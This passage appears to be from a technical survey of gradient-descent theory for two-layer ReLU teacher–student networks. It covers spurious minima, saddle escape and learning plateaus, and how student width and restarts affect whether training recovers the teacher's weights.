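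Du and colleagues proved that the start with both signs wrong ends at a spurious minimum with high probability if S*² is smaller than |a*|² divided by a polynomial in p. The proof requires the first term in the rate of a·a* to outweigh the second, which is at most 2S*². A random start in p dimensions is typically about 1/√p radians past 90 degrees, so S*² has to be below roughly 0.8|a*|²/√p. Under this condition, a single random start succeeds with probability between 1/4 and 3/4.

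At this minimum the filter points in exactly the opposite direction to w*. If S* = 0, the output weights are −a*/(π − 1), or about −0.47a*. On a patch where the teacher's output weight is positive, the teacher contributes a positive multiple of ReLU(z) and the student a positive multiple of −ReLU(−z), where z = w*·xᵢ. Both contributions increase with z, so the student partly matches the teacher, but its loss is still 78% of that of a student that always outputs zero.

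### When the trap disappears

Du and colleagues tested the procedure with patches of size 6, varying the number of patches and the ratio S*²/|a*|², and used 5,000 random starts per setting. The table gives the fraction of starts that recovered the teacher's weights. The last column gives a bound that follows from the formula for the spurious minimum.

| Patches k | Ratio 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | Trap exists only below ratio |
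|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.6 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 12.1 |
| 49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 16.3 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1 | 21.1 |
| 81 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 32.5 |

When the teacher's output weights sum to zero, the ball for a has radius zero, so a starts at exactly zero. The theorem does not cover this start, but the equations still apply. The term (g(t) − 1)|a*|² alone determines the sign of a·a*, so training succeeds if the initial angle is below 90 degrees, which happens half the time.

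For larger sums, the bound comes from the point where the filter is reversed and the output weights have settled. There,

a·a* = (1/(π − 1)) [ πS*²/(k + π − 1) − |a*|² ]

The reversed filter is stable only if this is negative, that is, when the ratio S*²/|a*|² is below 1 + (k − 1)/π. In every setting above the bound, all starts succeeded. The bound rises with k, so a given ratio is less helpful when there are more patches. A teacher with equal output weights has ratio k, the largest possible, so its reversed filter is never stable for k > 1.

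Du and colleagues left open how the success probability depends on k. A rough estimate assumes that the output weights settle before the filter has turned much. With r for the ratio and K = k + π − 1, a·a* then becomes positive if

g(t) > (1 − πr/K) / (1 − r/K)

For k = 25 and r = 4, this means an initial angle below about 105 degrees. In six dimensions, 71% of random directions qualify, and the measured success rate is 73%. For k = 100 and r = 25, the estimate is 89% and the measured rate is 90%. By the same estimate, failures at a fixed ratio become rare as the patch dimension grows. In 1,000 dimensions, almost every random direction is within 10 degrees of perpendicular to w*, so almost none makes an angle above 105 degrees with it.

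### Choosing the scale without knowing the teacher

The starting radius |S*|/√k depends on the teacher, which is unknown during training. Du and colleagues suggest halving the scale whenever training fails, since the theorem only requires the start to be small enough. Each new scale requires four more runs.

With Gaussian inputs, one can also compute the scale from the labels. A ReLU neuron with a unit weight vector has mean output 1/√(2π), so the average label is S*/√(2π), and multiplying by √(2π) gives S*. The step size in the theorem also depends on the teacher, through |a*| and the initial angle, so choosing it still takes some trial and error.

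### Fixing the output weights first

Two follow-up papers avoid the spurious minimum on the same teacher by getting a·a* positive before the filter can settle in the wrong direction.

In *Towards Understanding the Importance of Noise in Training Neural Networks*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2019) compute each gradient at a randomly shifted point and shrink the shifts over time. The first shifts are of order kp², while the filter has length 1, so the shifted filter points in a nearly random direction. Because g(t) + g(π − t) is at least 2, the average of g over random directions is slightly above 1, about 1 + 1/(2p). The output weights therefore move slightly in the right direction even if the filter is exactly reversed. Once a·a* is positive, the filter turns toward w*, and smaller shifts let both layers converge.

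The theorem covers every initial filter and every a in the ball of radius |S*|/√k. It guarantees recovery with probability at least 1 − δ in polynomial time, but only for step sizes of order 1/(k⁴p⁶) or smaller. In experiments on the 36 settings in the table, Zhou and colleagues started the noisy runs at the spurious minimum, and all 1,000 runs in each setting reached the teacher. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent with batches of four examples and no added noise also escaped the minimum every time, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

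*Towards Understanding the Importance of Shortcut Connections in Residual Networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) writes the student's filter as a fixed vector, with every entry 1/√p, plus a trainable part that starts at zero. This construction imitates the shortcut connections of residual networks. In the first stage of training, the step size is of order 1/k⁴ for the filter and 1/k² for the output weights. The filter stays within 75 degrees of w* while the output weights acquire the right sign. Both layers then train with the same step size.

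This does not depend on chance or need restarts, but it assumes that the true filter lies within 60 degrees of the fixed vector. Liu and colleagues justify this by citing others' observations that trained residual networks have small weights. Fewer than one in ten million random directions in 100 dimensions would satisfy the assumption.

### When patches overlap

If neighbouring patches share coordinates, gradient descent can fail even with fixed output weights. Brutzkus and Globerson studied a two-weight filter that moves one coordinate at a time, where the true filter is proportional to (−1, 1). If the student's first weight starts positive and its second negative, both keep their signs, so at least a quarter of random starts never reach the teacher. In experiments with more than 1,200 true filters of various sizes and overlaps, at least one start in 17 succeeded for each filter. At that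 rate, 76 independent starts give a 99% chance of success.

*Learning One Convolutional Layer with Overlapping Patches* (Goel, Klivans and Meka, 2018) replaces gradient descent with an algorithm called Convotron. Like GLMtron for a single neuron, Convotron leaves the activation's slope out of the update. It starts at zero and provably learns the filter for common patch layouts under mild conditions on the inputs.

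*Improved Learning of One-hidden-layer Convolutional Neural Networks with Overlaps* (Du and Goel, 2018) extends this to unknown output weights. The result assumes that each patch starts more than half a filter length after the previous one, and that the inputs are bounded, have identity covariance, and follow a distribution that is the same for x and −x. For such inputs, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 correlates with the input only through its linear part z/2, so the algorithm's first stage can treat the network as linear. A linear network computes the same function with (w, a) as with (−w, −a), so this stage finds the output weights only up to sign. The algorithm then runs Convotron with a and with −a, and keeps the result with the lower loss on fresh data. With high probability, it reaches a mean squared error of at most ε in polynomial time. This resembles trying all the signs in Du and colleagues'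 theorem, but takes two runs instead of four.

### Two neurons and a linear target

The convolutional results concern one shared filter, and those on gradient descent mostly assume unlimited data. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, trained both layers of an ordinary ReLU network on a finite sample. The labels are linear, y = u·x for a hidden vector u, and the student has two neurons:

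c₁ ReLU(w₁·x) − c₂ ReLU(w₂·x)

Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the linear function u·x is a teacher with two neurons, whose weights are u and −u. A student with positive c₁ and c₂ matches it only if c₁w₁ = u and c₂w₂ = −u, so a student that learns the function also recovers the teacher's weights up to rescaling.

At every other stationary point with positive c₁ and c₂, both neurons point along u or both point along −u. These points satisfy c₁w₁ = (b + 1)u and c₂w₂ = bu, with b > 0 or b < −1. For b > 0, the student computes ReLU(u·x), which is correct on half the inputs and zero on the other half. All the error occurs where neither neuron is active, so the gradient is zero. The loss is |u|²/4, half that of a student that always outputs zero. These points are saddles without a direction of negative curvature, so general theorems about escaping saddle points do not apply.

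Tinaz and colleagues draw w₁ and w₂ from a Gaussian with variance σ²/d per coordinate, and give c₁ and c₂ positive random values of similar size to the lengths of w₁ and w₂. They show that gradient descent avoids the saddles in three phases:

1. **Alignment.** While all weights are tiny, the student's output is close to zero and each step adds a multiple of c₁u to w₁ and subtracts a multiple of c₂u from w₂. Both neurons get within 9 degrees of their targets.
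2. **Growth.** The weight vectors and output weights grow together until c₁ and c₂ reach at least √|u|/4. This takes a number of steps proportional to log(√|u|/σ).
3. **Refinement.** The squared gradient is now at least a constant times the loss, so the error in c₁w₁ and c₂w₂ shrinks by a constant factor per step.

The theorem requires n ≥ Cd Gaussian examples for a constant C, which is the best possible order because u has d unknown entries. Gradient descent uses the same examples at every step. The difference between the sample gradient and the population gradient is proportional to the remaining error, so it vanishes as the student approaches the solution and does not prevent exact recovery. The probability of failure is at most Ce^(−cd), for another constant c.

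The proof requires σ to be at most about 10⁻³⁵⁷ √|u|, which is smaller than the smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic. The experiments, with d = 100, succeeded with both ordinary and small starting scales.

The tiny failure probability also depends on always starting the student with one positive and one negative output weight. If the output weights are Gaussian instead, they have the same sign half the time. Both neurons then turn toward the same side of u, and in the experiments only these runs got stuck. Tinaz and colleagues state that with Gaussian output weights and two hidden neurons, a constant failure probability is unavoidable, however large d is.

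The chance that all the signs agree is 1/8 with four neurons and halves with each additional neuron. In experiments with four neurons, gradient descent typically reached zero loss, but no single neuron lined up with u or −u. Instead, the sum of the neurons with positive output weights recovered u, and the sum of those with negative output weights recovered −u.

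## Two ReLU neurons: recovery from almost every start

The linear target at the end of the last section is equivalent to a teacher with two neurons that point in opposite directions. Li and colleagues studied teachers with unit weight vectors v₁ and v₂ at most 90 degrees apart. The student also has two neurons, with weights w₁ and w₂, and every output weight is fixed at 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and training is gradient flow on the population loss.

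From almost every start, the student's weights converge to the teacher's, up to swapping the two neurons. The exceptions form a set of volume zero, so a Gaussian start of any scale avoids them with probability 1, and restarts are unnecessary.

### Every stationary point

Tian studied this problem in 2017. The gradient is zero if both students point along the average of the two teacher vectors and their lengths add up to the right total. Only the total matters, so there are infinitely many such points, and they are saddles. To exclude other stationary points in the plane of v₁ and v₂, Tian needed a certain function of the angles to be positive when a teacher vector lies between the two students and negative when it doesn't. Tian found no exception on a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 points but did not prove the condition. If it holds, two different students in the plane cannot be at a stationary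 point when both lie between the teacher vectors or both lie outside. The cases with one student inside and one outside, or with a student off the plane, stayed open.

Li and colleagues credit Tian with the broader conjecture that this loss has no spurious local minima. Wu, Luo and Lee showed in *No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network* (2018) that all local minima are global. According to Li and colleagues, that result covers only perpendicular teacher vectors and students held at length 1. The 2026 paper settles the conjecture for all angles up to 90 degrees by listing every stationary point where both students are nonzero.

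Let b be the unit vector along v₁ + v₂, and c the unit vector along v₁ − v₂. Apart from the teacher's own weights, every point on the list is a saddle, with some direction in which the loss curves downward. For perpendicular teacher vectors, the paper's formulas give these values:

| Stationary point | Students | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | v₁ and v₂ | 0 |
| Saddles outside the teacher plane | Length 0.847 each, tilted 29° from b to opposite sides of the plane | 0.074 |
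| Saddle in the teacher plane | 1.511 b and −0.097 b | 0.086 |
| Saddles in the teacher plane | Both along b, lengths adding to 1.511 | 0.089 |
| Saddles in the teacher plane | Both along −b, lengths adding to 0.097 | 0.657 |

For comparison, a student with all weights at zero has a loss of 1/2 + 1/(2π) ≈ 0.659.

The proof begins by reducing d dimensions to three. Setting the gradient in w₁ to zero gives

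(π − θ₁) v₁ + (π − θ₂) v₂ + A w₁ − (π − γ) w₂ = 0

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles from w₁ to the teacher vectors, γ is the angle between the students, and A is a number. Now look only at the components perpendicular to the teacher plane. The first two terms drop out, so the perpendicular part of w₂ must be a multiple of that of w₁. (If γ = π, the students lie on one line and this is true anyway.) The two teacher vectors and the two students therefore fit into three dimensions, however large d is.

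Li and colleagues then show that if either student leaves the teacher plane, neither has any component along c, and the two are mirror images of each other across the plane. The only remaining unknown is the tilt angle, which is the single root of an equation. If both students lie in the plane, a longer case analysis shows that the only possibilities are the teacher and the three kinds of saddle in the table.

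The list omits points where a student has zero weights, because the gradient is undefined there, but these are not local minima either. If w₂ = 0 and w₁ is nonzero, changing w₂ to a tiny positive multiple of −w₁ lowers the loss, because the new neuron never fires at the same time as the first one and its output correlates positively with the teacher's. If both weights are zero, a tiny step in any direction lowers the loss.

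The absence of spurious minima isn't enough to prove convergence, so Li and colleagues also show that, from almost every start, neither weight vector ever reaches zero and the path settles at a single stationary point. The downward curvature at each saddle then implies that only a set of starts of volume zero can end at a saddle.

### First the average direction

While the students are tiny, they hardly affect each other. Each one feels the teacher's pull,

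( (π − θ₁) v₁ + (π − θ₂) v₂ ) / (2π)

In high dimension a random student is nearly perpendicular to both teacher vectors, so this is about (v₁ + v₂)/4 for both students. They turn quickly toward b because their turning speed is inversely proportional to their length. Li and colleagues proved that a student of fixed length correlates best with the teacher when it points along b. The same is true for teacher vectors up to about 127.5 degrees apart, and beyond that angle b is not even a local optimum.

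Once both students point along b, their lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ grow at the same rate,

R/2 − (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2, with R = (2/π) ( (π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2) )

where α is the angle between the teacher vectors. The total length approaches R exponentially and the difference between the lengths never changes. After a small start the difference is small too, so the students approach the saddle where both equal (R/2)b. With a small enough Gaussian start, they get within any chosen distance of this saddle in a time that does not depend on d, with probability at least 1 − 6e^(−cd) for some constant c > 0.

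At 90 degrees, R is 1.511 and the loss has dropped from 0.659 to 0.089. The two students together compute 1.511 ReLU(b·x), the best fit possible with a single neuron.

Even student neurons that start in the right direction take this route. Tian simulated perpendicular teacher vectors, starting each student neuron along its own teacher vector with length 0.001. The students' overlaps with the other teacher vectors first grew, then fell back to zero. For perpendicular teacher vectors, Tian also proved recovery for any number of neurons from special symmetric starts, in which each student neuron has a component x along its own teacher vector and a component y along every other. If x is even slightly larger than y, training recovers the teacher, and if x = y, it ends at the saddle. Constructing such a start requires knowing the teacher, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't provide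 a training method.

### Why the students separate

Suppose both students are at w = (R/2)b, and we move one by a small vector εu and the other by −εu, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to b. Two parts of the loss depend on the students.

The first is half the mean square of the student's output. For nearly parallel neurons this is |w₁ + w₂|²/4, up to terms of third order in the angle between them, so the split leaves it unchanged.

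The second is the average product of the student's and teacher's outputs, which enters with a minus sign. This product rises because the ReLU is convex, so the average of ReLU((w + εu)·x) and ReLU((w − εu)·x) is at least ReLU(w·x), and larger for inputs near the crease where b·x = 0. The loss therefore falls.

How fast it falls depends on u. The gain is proportional to the average of (u·x)² over the crease, weighted by the teacher's output there, and on the crease the teacher outputs sin(α/2)|z|, where z = c·x. If u = c, the average is E|z|³. If u is perpendicular to the teacher plane, it is E|z|. For a standard normal z the first is exactly twice the second. The gap between the students therefore grows like e^(μs) in training time s inside the teacher plane, with

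μ = 4 sin(α/2) / (πR)

and at half that rate outside the plane. At 90 degrees μ is about 0.60, so each unit of time multiplies the gap by 1.8 inside the plane and by 1.35 outside.

Only the split inside the plane leads toward the teacher, while a split outside it leads toward the saddles with loss 0.074. Of the perpendicular directions, one lies inside the plane and d − 2 lie outside, so at a random start the total gap outside is about √d times the gap inside. The gap inside has to become larger than the gap outside for training to move toward the teacher.

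### How the wait depends on the dimension

Let D be the gap between the students along c, and ℓ their common length. Before the students reach the saddle they are shorter, and the gap grows faster, at rate μR/(2ℓ). Combined with the equation for the lengths, this gives

D = D₀ (ℓ/ℓ₀)^μ e^(μs)

where D₀ and ℓ₀ are the values at the start. The students have separated once D is of order 1, which happens, up to a constant, at time

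s ≈ (1/μ) log(1/D₀) − log(1/ℓ₀)

If every initial weight has standard deviation σ, then D₀ is about σ, because it is the difference between two single coordinates. The length ℓ₀ is about σ√d. Substituting both gives

s ≈ (1/μ − 1) log(1/σ) + (1/2) log d

So the initial gap is the same in every dimension, and the ½ log d term comes from the students' initial lengths. Students in higher dimensions start longer, so they spend less time in the stage where short vectors separate quickly. If σ shrinks as d grows so that ℓ₀ stays fixed, the gap starts at about ℓ₀/√d, and the wait grows as log d/(2μ), or 0.84 log d at 90 degrees. Either way, the wait grows logarithmically with d, as expected for a direction whose signal is quadratic.

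Li and colleagues proved the formula in terms of D₀ and ℓ₀, up to an additive constant that does not depend on d. They also measured the time with σ = 0.0001 at several teacher angles, averaging five random starts per point. The fitted slopes against log d were between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the predicted 1/2. With a slope of 1/2, going from 100 to 10,000 dimensions adds only 2.3 units of time. Once the students had separated, they took nearly the same time to reach the teacher in every dimension.

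The theorem on the waiting time covers far fewer starts than the theorem on convergence. It requires both students to start on b's side, with components along c of opposite signs. A Gaussian start meets these sign conditions with probability 1/8. The students must also have similar lengths and a gap D₀ that is not unusually small, so the theorem covers at most one start in eight. With 35 independent starts, there is a 99% chance that at least one has the right signs. The other starts probably behave much the same, since the estimate above depends only on D₀ and ℓ₀, and the experiments used unrestricted random starts. Proving a time bound that holds with high probability remains an open problem.

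The theorem also requires σd to be small, up to logarithmic factors. By the same estimate, when the gap inside the teacher plane reaches order 1, the total gap outside it is about √(σd). If σd is far below 1, the students therefore separate almost entirely within the plane. The common choice σ = 1/√d gives σd = √d, which badly violates this condition.

### Plateaus in the physics of learning

When training slows near a saddle, the learning curve flattens into a plateau. Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995) analysed such plateaus with methods from statistical physics. Their neurons use the error function, an S-shaped activation, and each training step uses a fresh example. When the input dimension is very large, the inner products among the student and teacher vectors are enough to describe training, and they follow a closed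 set of differential equations.

With three students and three perpendicular teacher vectors, the students soon had nearly equal overlaps with all the teachers, and the loss stalled at about 0.02. Saad and Solla traced the stall to an unstable fixed point of the equations. Tiny differences from the random start grew until each student specialised in one teacher neuron. For small learning rates, the plateau's length was inversely proportional to the learning rate. Their formula gives an escape rate of about 0.066 for two neurons, a ninth of the ReLU's 0.60. The plateau's length also depends logarithmically on the initial asymmetry, as in the formula for s. *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020) attributes this to the repulsion of the fixed point.

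In *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, Straat and Biehl (2019) solved the equations for two ReLU students and two perpendicular teacher vectors. All four overlaps stayed near 0.52 on the plateau, and the escape rate was 0.24. These values fit the saddles outside the teacher plane, where the overlaps are 0.525 and the rate is 0.24, much better than the saddle where both students equal (R/2)b, where the overlaps would be 0.534 and the rate 0.60.

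The difference comes from the starting weights. Straat and Biehl began with perpendicular students of length 0.45 and 0.55 whose overlaps with the teacher were at most 0.001. The students therefore differed about 500 times as much outside the teacher plane as inside it, and they reached an outside saddle long before they could separate within the plane. In *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks*, Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025) also found two unstable fixed points for a similar problem. One caused the plateau, and the other, with identical student vectors, played no part in their runs.

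For starts of ordinary size, the relevant rate is therefore 0.24. The gap inside the plane starts at about 1/√d, so the linear estimate of the wait is roughly 2.1 log d. That is still short, and almost all of these starts lead to the teacher, but no theorem bounds how long they take.

### Finite steps, unequal teachers and wider angles

Gradient flow on the population loss assumes unlimited data and infinitely small steps, and Li and colleagues do not say how many examples would suffice. Citton and colleagues studied larger steps, using one fresh example per step and scaling the step size as η/d. As η grew, the plateau became shorter and its loss higher. Above η ≈ 1.22 the loss rose for part of the run, and above about 1.26 the weights grew without limit.

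Their teacher vectors had lengths 1 and √2, so plateaus also occur when the lengths are unequal. The proof covers only equal lengths. With unequal lengths, the labels already correlate linearly with c, so the problem no longer divides cleanly into an easy direction b and a hard direction c. The proof also applies only when the output weights are fixed. Training them as well could bring back the wrong signs that trap the convolutional student.

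Zimmermann and colleagues have a result about the loss landscape that covers teacher vectors more than 90 degrees apart. Their networks have a skip connection, which adds a linear function of the input to the output. If the teacher's vectors span at most a plane, every local minimum with nonnegative output weights fits the teacher exactly, whatever the angles between the vectors. An exact fit may still have the wrong weights, because the linear term can compensate for a reversed neuron.

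*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) shows that networks with 6 to 20 neurons and no skip connection do have spurious minima.

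## Three or more neurons: local minima that stop training short

With two neurons, training recovers the teacher's weights from almost every start if the teacher's vectors are at most 90 degrees apart. Wider networks have no such general guarantee. When the teacher has six perpendicular neurons and the student has the same width, a few random starts in a thousand end at a spurious local minimum. When both networks have 20 neurons, more than nine in ten starts do. As in the two-neuron case, the inputs are Gaussian, the loss is the population loss, and every output weight stays at 1 unless stated otherwise.

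### A proof that starts from a failed run

Safran and Shamir proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that these minima exist for perpendicular unit teacher vectors at every width from 6 to 20. They had no formula for the stationary points, so they searched for candidates by running gradient descent from random starts. They stopped each run when the gradient with respect to each neuron's weights had norm below 10⁻⁹, and kept the endpoints whose loss was clearly above zero.

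Such an endpoint is only close to a stationary point, so the proof has to show that a true minimum lies nearby. Suppose that at the endpoint the gradient has length at most ε, the loss curves upward in every direction at a rate of at least λ > 0, and the third derivatives nearby are at most B. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

If ε is tiny, this is positive everywhere on some small sphere around the endpoint. The loss has a lowest point on or inside the sphere, and that point cannot be on the sphere, so it is a local minimum. It is not global, because the loss cannot drop to zero over so short a distance. For six neurons, λ is about 0.0047, the sphere has a radius of about 10⁻⁷, and the loss is 0.025. Safran and Shamir checked all the bounds with symbolic arithmetic, which rules out rounding errors.

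The minima persist when the input has more dimensions than the teacher has neurons. If the teacher's weight vectors are Gaussian, the minima exist with probability at least 1 − e^(−cd), where d is the input dimension and c > 0 is a constant. This is because high-dimensional random vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. With fewer than six perpendicular neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach the global minimum, though this doesn't prove that no spurious minimum exists.

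### One neuron points the wrong way

Let the teacher's vectors v₁, …, v₆ be the coordinate axes. In the six-neuron minimum, five of the student's neurons each lie about 18 degrees from a different one of v₂, …, v₆. Each has a component of 0.987 along that vector, 0.308 along v₁ and −0.050 along each of the other four. The sixth neuron has a component of −0.602 along v₁ and 0.224 along each of the other axes, so it is 140 degrees from v₁, the only teacher vector with no student neuron near it.

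This arrangement is stable because of the identity

ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2

The |z|/2 part is the same for v₁ and −v₁, so reversing a neuron makes only the linear part wrong. If the other five neurons matched their teacher neurons exactly, reversing the sixth would change the output by v₁·x and give a loss of 1/2.

The other neurons can supply most of the missing linear function by leaning toward v₁. A neuron with a component of 0.308 along v₁ adds 0.308x₁ to the output whenever it is active, which is about half the time, so the five together add roughly 0.77x₁. Where x₁ is positive, this replaces the missing neuron. Where x₁ is negative, it makes the output too low, but the reversed neuron is active there and corrects most of the error. Leaning this way lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.025.

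To reach the teacher, the reversed neuron would have to turn around while the other five straightened up. Any small step in that direction raises the loss. The student's loss of 0.025 is only 0.6% of the loss from always outputting zero, so the 99% stopping rule from the first section would accept this student.

### Success rates by width

Safran and Shamir also measured how often gradient descent ends at a spurious minimum, using 1,000 random starts per setting. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, repeated the measurement with 10,000 starts per setting. The table gives the percentage of trapped runs in each study. The restarts column uses the second study's rate of reaching the global minimum.

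| Teacher neurons | Equal width, 1,000 starts | Equal width, 10,000 starts | Starts for a 99% chance at equal width | One extra neuron, 1,000 starts | One extra neuron, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 33.3 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 58.5 | 54.6 | 8 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 14 | 73.6 | 71.7 | 14 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| 16 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 25 | 18.0 | 28.6 |
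| 17 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 33 | 20.9 | 36.9 |
| 19 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 61 | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 87 | not run | not run |

Restarts are therefore a workable remedy at these widths. Safran and Shamir found no endpoint with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, so successful runs can be recognized by their low loss. But between 14 and 20 neurons, each added neuron lowers the success rate by about a quarter. If that trend continued, a width of 40 would require more than 20,000 starts. These rates come from experiments, because the theorem proves that the minima exist but doesn't establish how often training ends at them.

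The two studies agree closely at equal width but less well when the student has one extra neuron, which may be because they decide differently when a run is over. Huang's (2026) master's thesis on the same simulations, *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, counts a run as trapped if its loss is at least 0.001 and all the tracked quantities change at rates below 0.001. A run moving slowly past a saddle point can meet that test. Safran and Shamir used a far stricter gradient threshold and verified the endpoints they counted.

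### Replacing the weights by their overlaps

Huang and colleagues explain where the trapped runs end up. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on two tables of inner products, Q for the overlaps between student neurons and R for those between student and teacher neurons. As in Saad and Solla's analysis, these overlaps follow a closed system of differential equations that does not involve the input dimension. A student with 17 neurons and 784 inputs has 13,328 weights, but Q and R together have only 442 distinct entries. The stable fixed points of the equations are the local minima of the loss.

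Stochastic gradient descent reaches the same endpoints if it uses a fresh example at each step and its learning rate shrinks as the dimension grows, because it then follows the same equations in the limit.

The simulations ended at a few distinct loss values. Huang and colleagues found that each value corresponded to a number k₁ of reversed student neurons, those whose overlap with their teacher is negative. The global minimum has k₁ = 0, and the six-neuron minimum above has k₁ = 1.

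Within a family, the reversed neurons are interchangeable, and so are the others. This reduces R to six unknown numbers and Q to five. Setting their rates of change to zero gives eleven equations, and the losses of the solutions match the peaks in the simulated losses. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that the student's vectors lie in the span of the teacher's vectors at any such minimum. When the teacher's vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, R therefore determines Q, and only six of the eleven numbers are independent.

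For 17 random teacher vectors in 784 dimensions, Huang reports losses of about 0.0125, 0.0240, 0.0354, 0.0453 and 0.0543 for the families with one to five reversed neurons. Each reversal adds roughly 0.01 to the loss and makes the aligned neurons lean further. Beyond some number of reversals, the arrangement becomes unstable.

The equations do not prove that the list is complete, because Huang started the equation solver from the endpoints of simulations, so it could find only families that training had already reached. Safran and Shamir report a different kind of minimum for eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons. Seven student neurons lie close to seven teachers, and the other two point away from the eighth teacher.

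### Why the wrong arrangements have so much symmetry

The six-neuron minimum has 36 weights, but they take only five different values. Reordering the five aligned teachers and their students in the same way leaves the table of weights unchanged. The global minimum has this symmetry for all six neurons, so the spurious minimum has lost only a little of it. Huang and colleagues credit this observation to Arjevani and Field, who called it the principle of least symmetry breaking.

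Symmetry makes it possible to analyze the minima exactly. The five values satisfy five equations in which the width appears only as a parameter, so a wider network does not add equations or unknowns. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used this structure to derive estimates of the loss at different minima, for finite numbers of inputs and neurons. Arjevani (2023), in *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, distinguishes infinite families of minima whose loss tends to zero as the dimension grows from those whose loss stays bounded away from zero. Stochastic gradient descent avoids the second kind in practice.

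With 17 neurons, there are 17 ways to choose one teacher neuron whose student is reversed, 136 ways to choose two and 680 ways to choose three, ignoring the order of the student's neurons. Gradient flow reached the correct arrangement in 13.09% of runs. It ended with one reversed neuron in 27.52% of runs, or 1.6% for each choice, and with two in 29.05%, or 0.2% for each choice. Each wrong arrangement is therefore less likely than the correct one, but there are far more wrong arrangements.

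### What an extra neuron does

For a teacher with 17 neurons, the share of 10,000 starts that ended in each family depends strongly on the width of the student:

| Reversed student neurons | Student width 17 | Student width 18 | Student width 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
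| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The remaining runs, about 4% at width 17 and 19% at width 18, presumably had more reversed neurons or had not settled. With 33 independent starts at width 17, the chance of at least one success is 99%. Six starts are enough at width 18, and a single start nearly always succeeds at width 19.

A second table in the same paper gives a lower success rate, 77.50%, for plain gradient descent at width 19. Huang and colleagues do not explain the gap, and their remark about slow convergence concerns a variant that keeps every student vector at a fixed length. Some runs in the second table may have stopped before their loss had fallen far enough to count as successes, because extra neurons slow the final stage of convergence to the teacher. The higher figure fits the earlier evidence better. Safran and Shamir found no spurious minimum in 1,000 runs with 17 teacher and 19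 student neurons, whereas a 22.5% failure rate would have produced about 225.

One more neuron helps because it can create a direction in which the loss falls from a spurious minimum. At a spurious minimum where the student and teacher have equal width, splitting one student neuron w into two neurons w/2 leaves the function unchanged, so the gradient is still zero. As in the two-neuron case, moving the halves apart along a direction u perpendicular to w raises their combined output near the crease w·x = 0 and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The loss therefore falls if the student's total output, averaged over the crease with weight (u·x)², is below the teacher's.

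If one averages over all directions u, the test becomes a comparison of mean outputs. On the crease of w, a neuron with vector v at an angle θ to w has a mean output of

|v| sin θ / √(2π)

In the six-neuron minimum, the student's mean output on the crease of the reversed neuron is 2.07 and the teacher's is 2.17. On the crease of an aligned neuron, the values are 1.97 and 2.10. The student's mean is lower because a neuron outputs zero on its own crease, so only five of the six contribute. All of the teacher's neurons contribute, since none is parallel to that student neuron. Splitting any of the six neurons therefore creates a direction in which the loss decreases.

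Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved more generally that splitting a neuron turns a spurious minimum into a saddle point under certain conditions on the weights. Huang and colleagues tested the effect numerically. They added a neuron with zero weights to a spurious minimum, disturbed all the weights slightly and let training continue. At equal width, the student returned to the minimum, but with the extra neuron it moved away.

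The wider student can still end at other points with nonzero loss. With 18 student neurons, the family with one reversed neuron disappears, but families with two or more survive in a new form. In the equations for these families, the extra neuron does not shrink to zero and overlaps equally with all the teachers whose students are reversed. It also lowers the loss, which is about 0.0117 with two reversed neurons, compared with 0.0240 at width 17. These points do not come from splitting a neuron of an old minimum, so the splitting theorem does not exclude them.

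Huang and colleagues also looked for low-loss paths between copies of the same minimum that differ only in the order of the neurons. They placed a chain of intermediate points between two copies and relaxed it by gradient descent. At equal width, every path crossed a barrier. With one extra neuron, they reported paths of constant loss for most pairs and concluded that isolated minima had merged into connected sets. Huang is more cautious in the thesis, where paths at width 18 often slid down to zero loss, and treats the method as exploratory because the result depends on numerical details such as the spacing of the points.

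### Other training methods and activations

Training the output weights as well makes little difference when the student and teacher have equal width. For a teacher with 17 neurons, Huang and colleagues measured success rates from 10,000 random starts of 13.24% at student width 17, 67.91% at width 18 and 99.48% at width 19.

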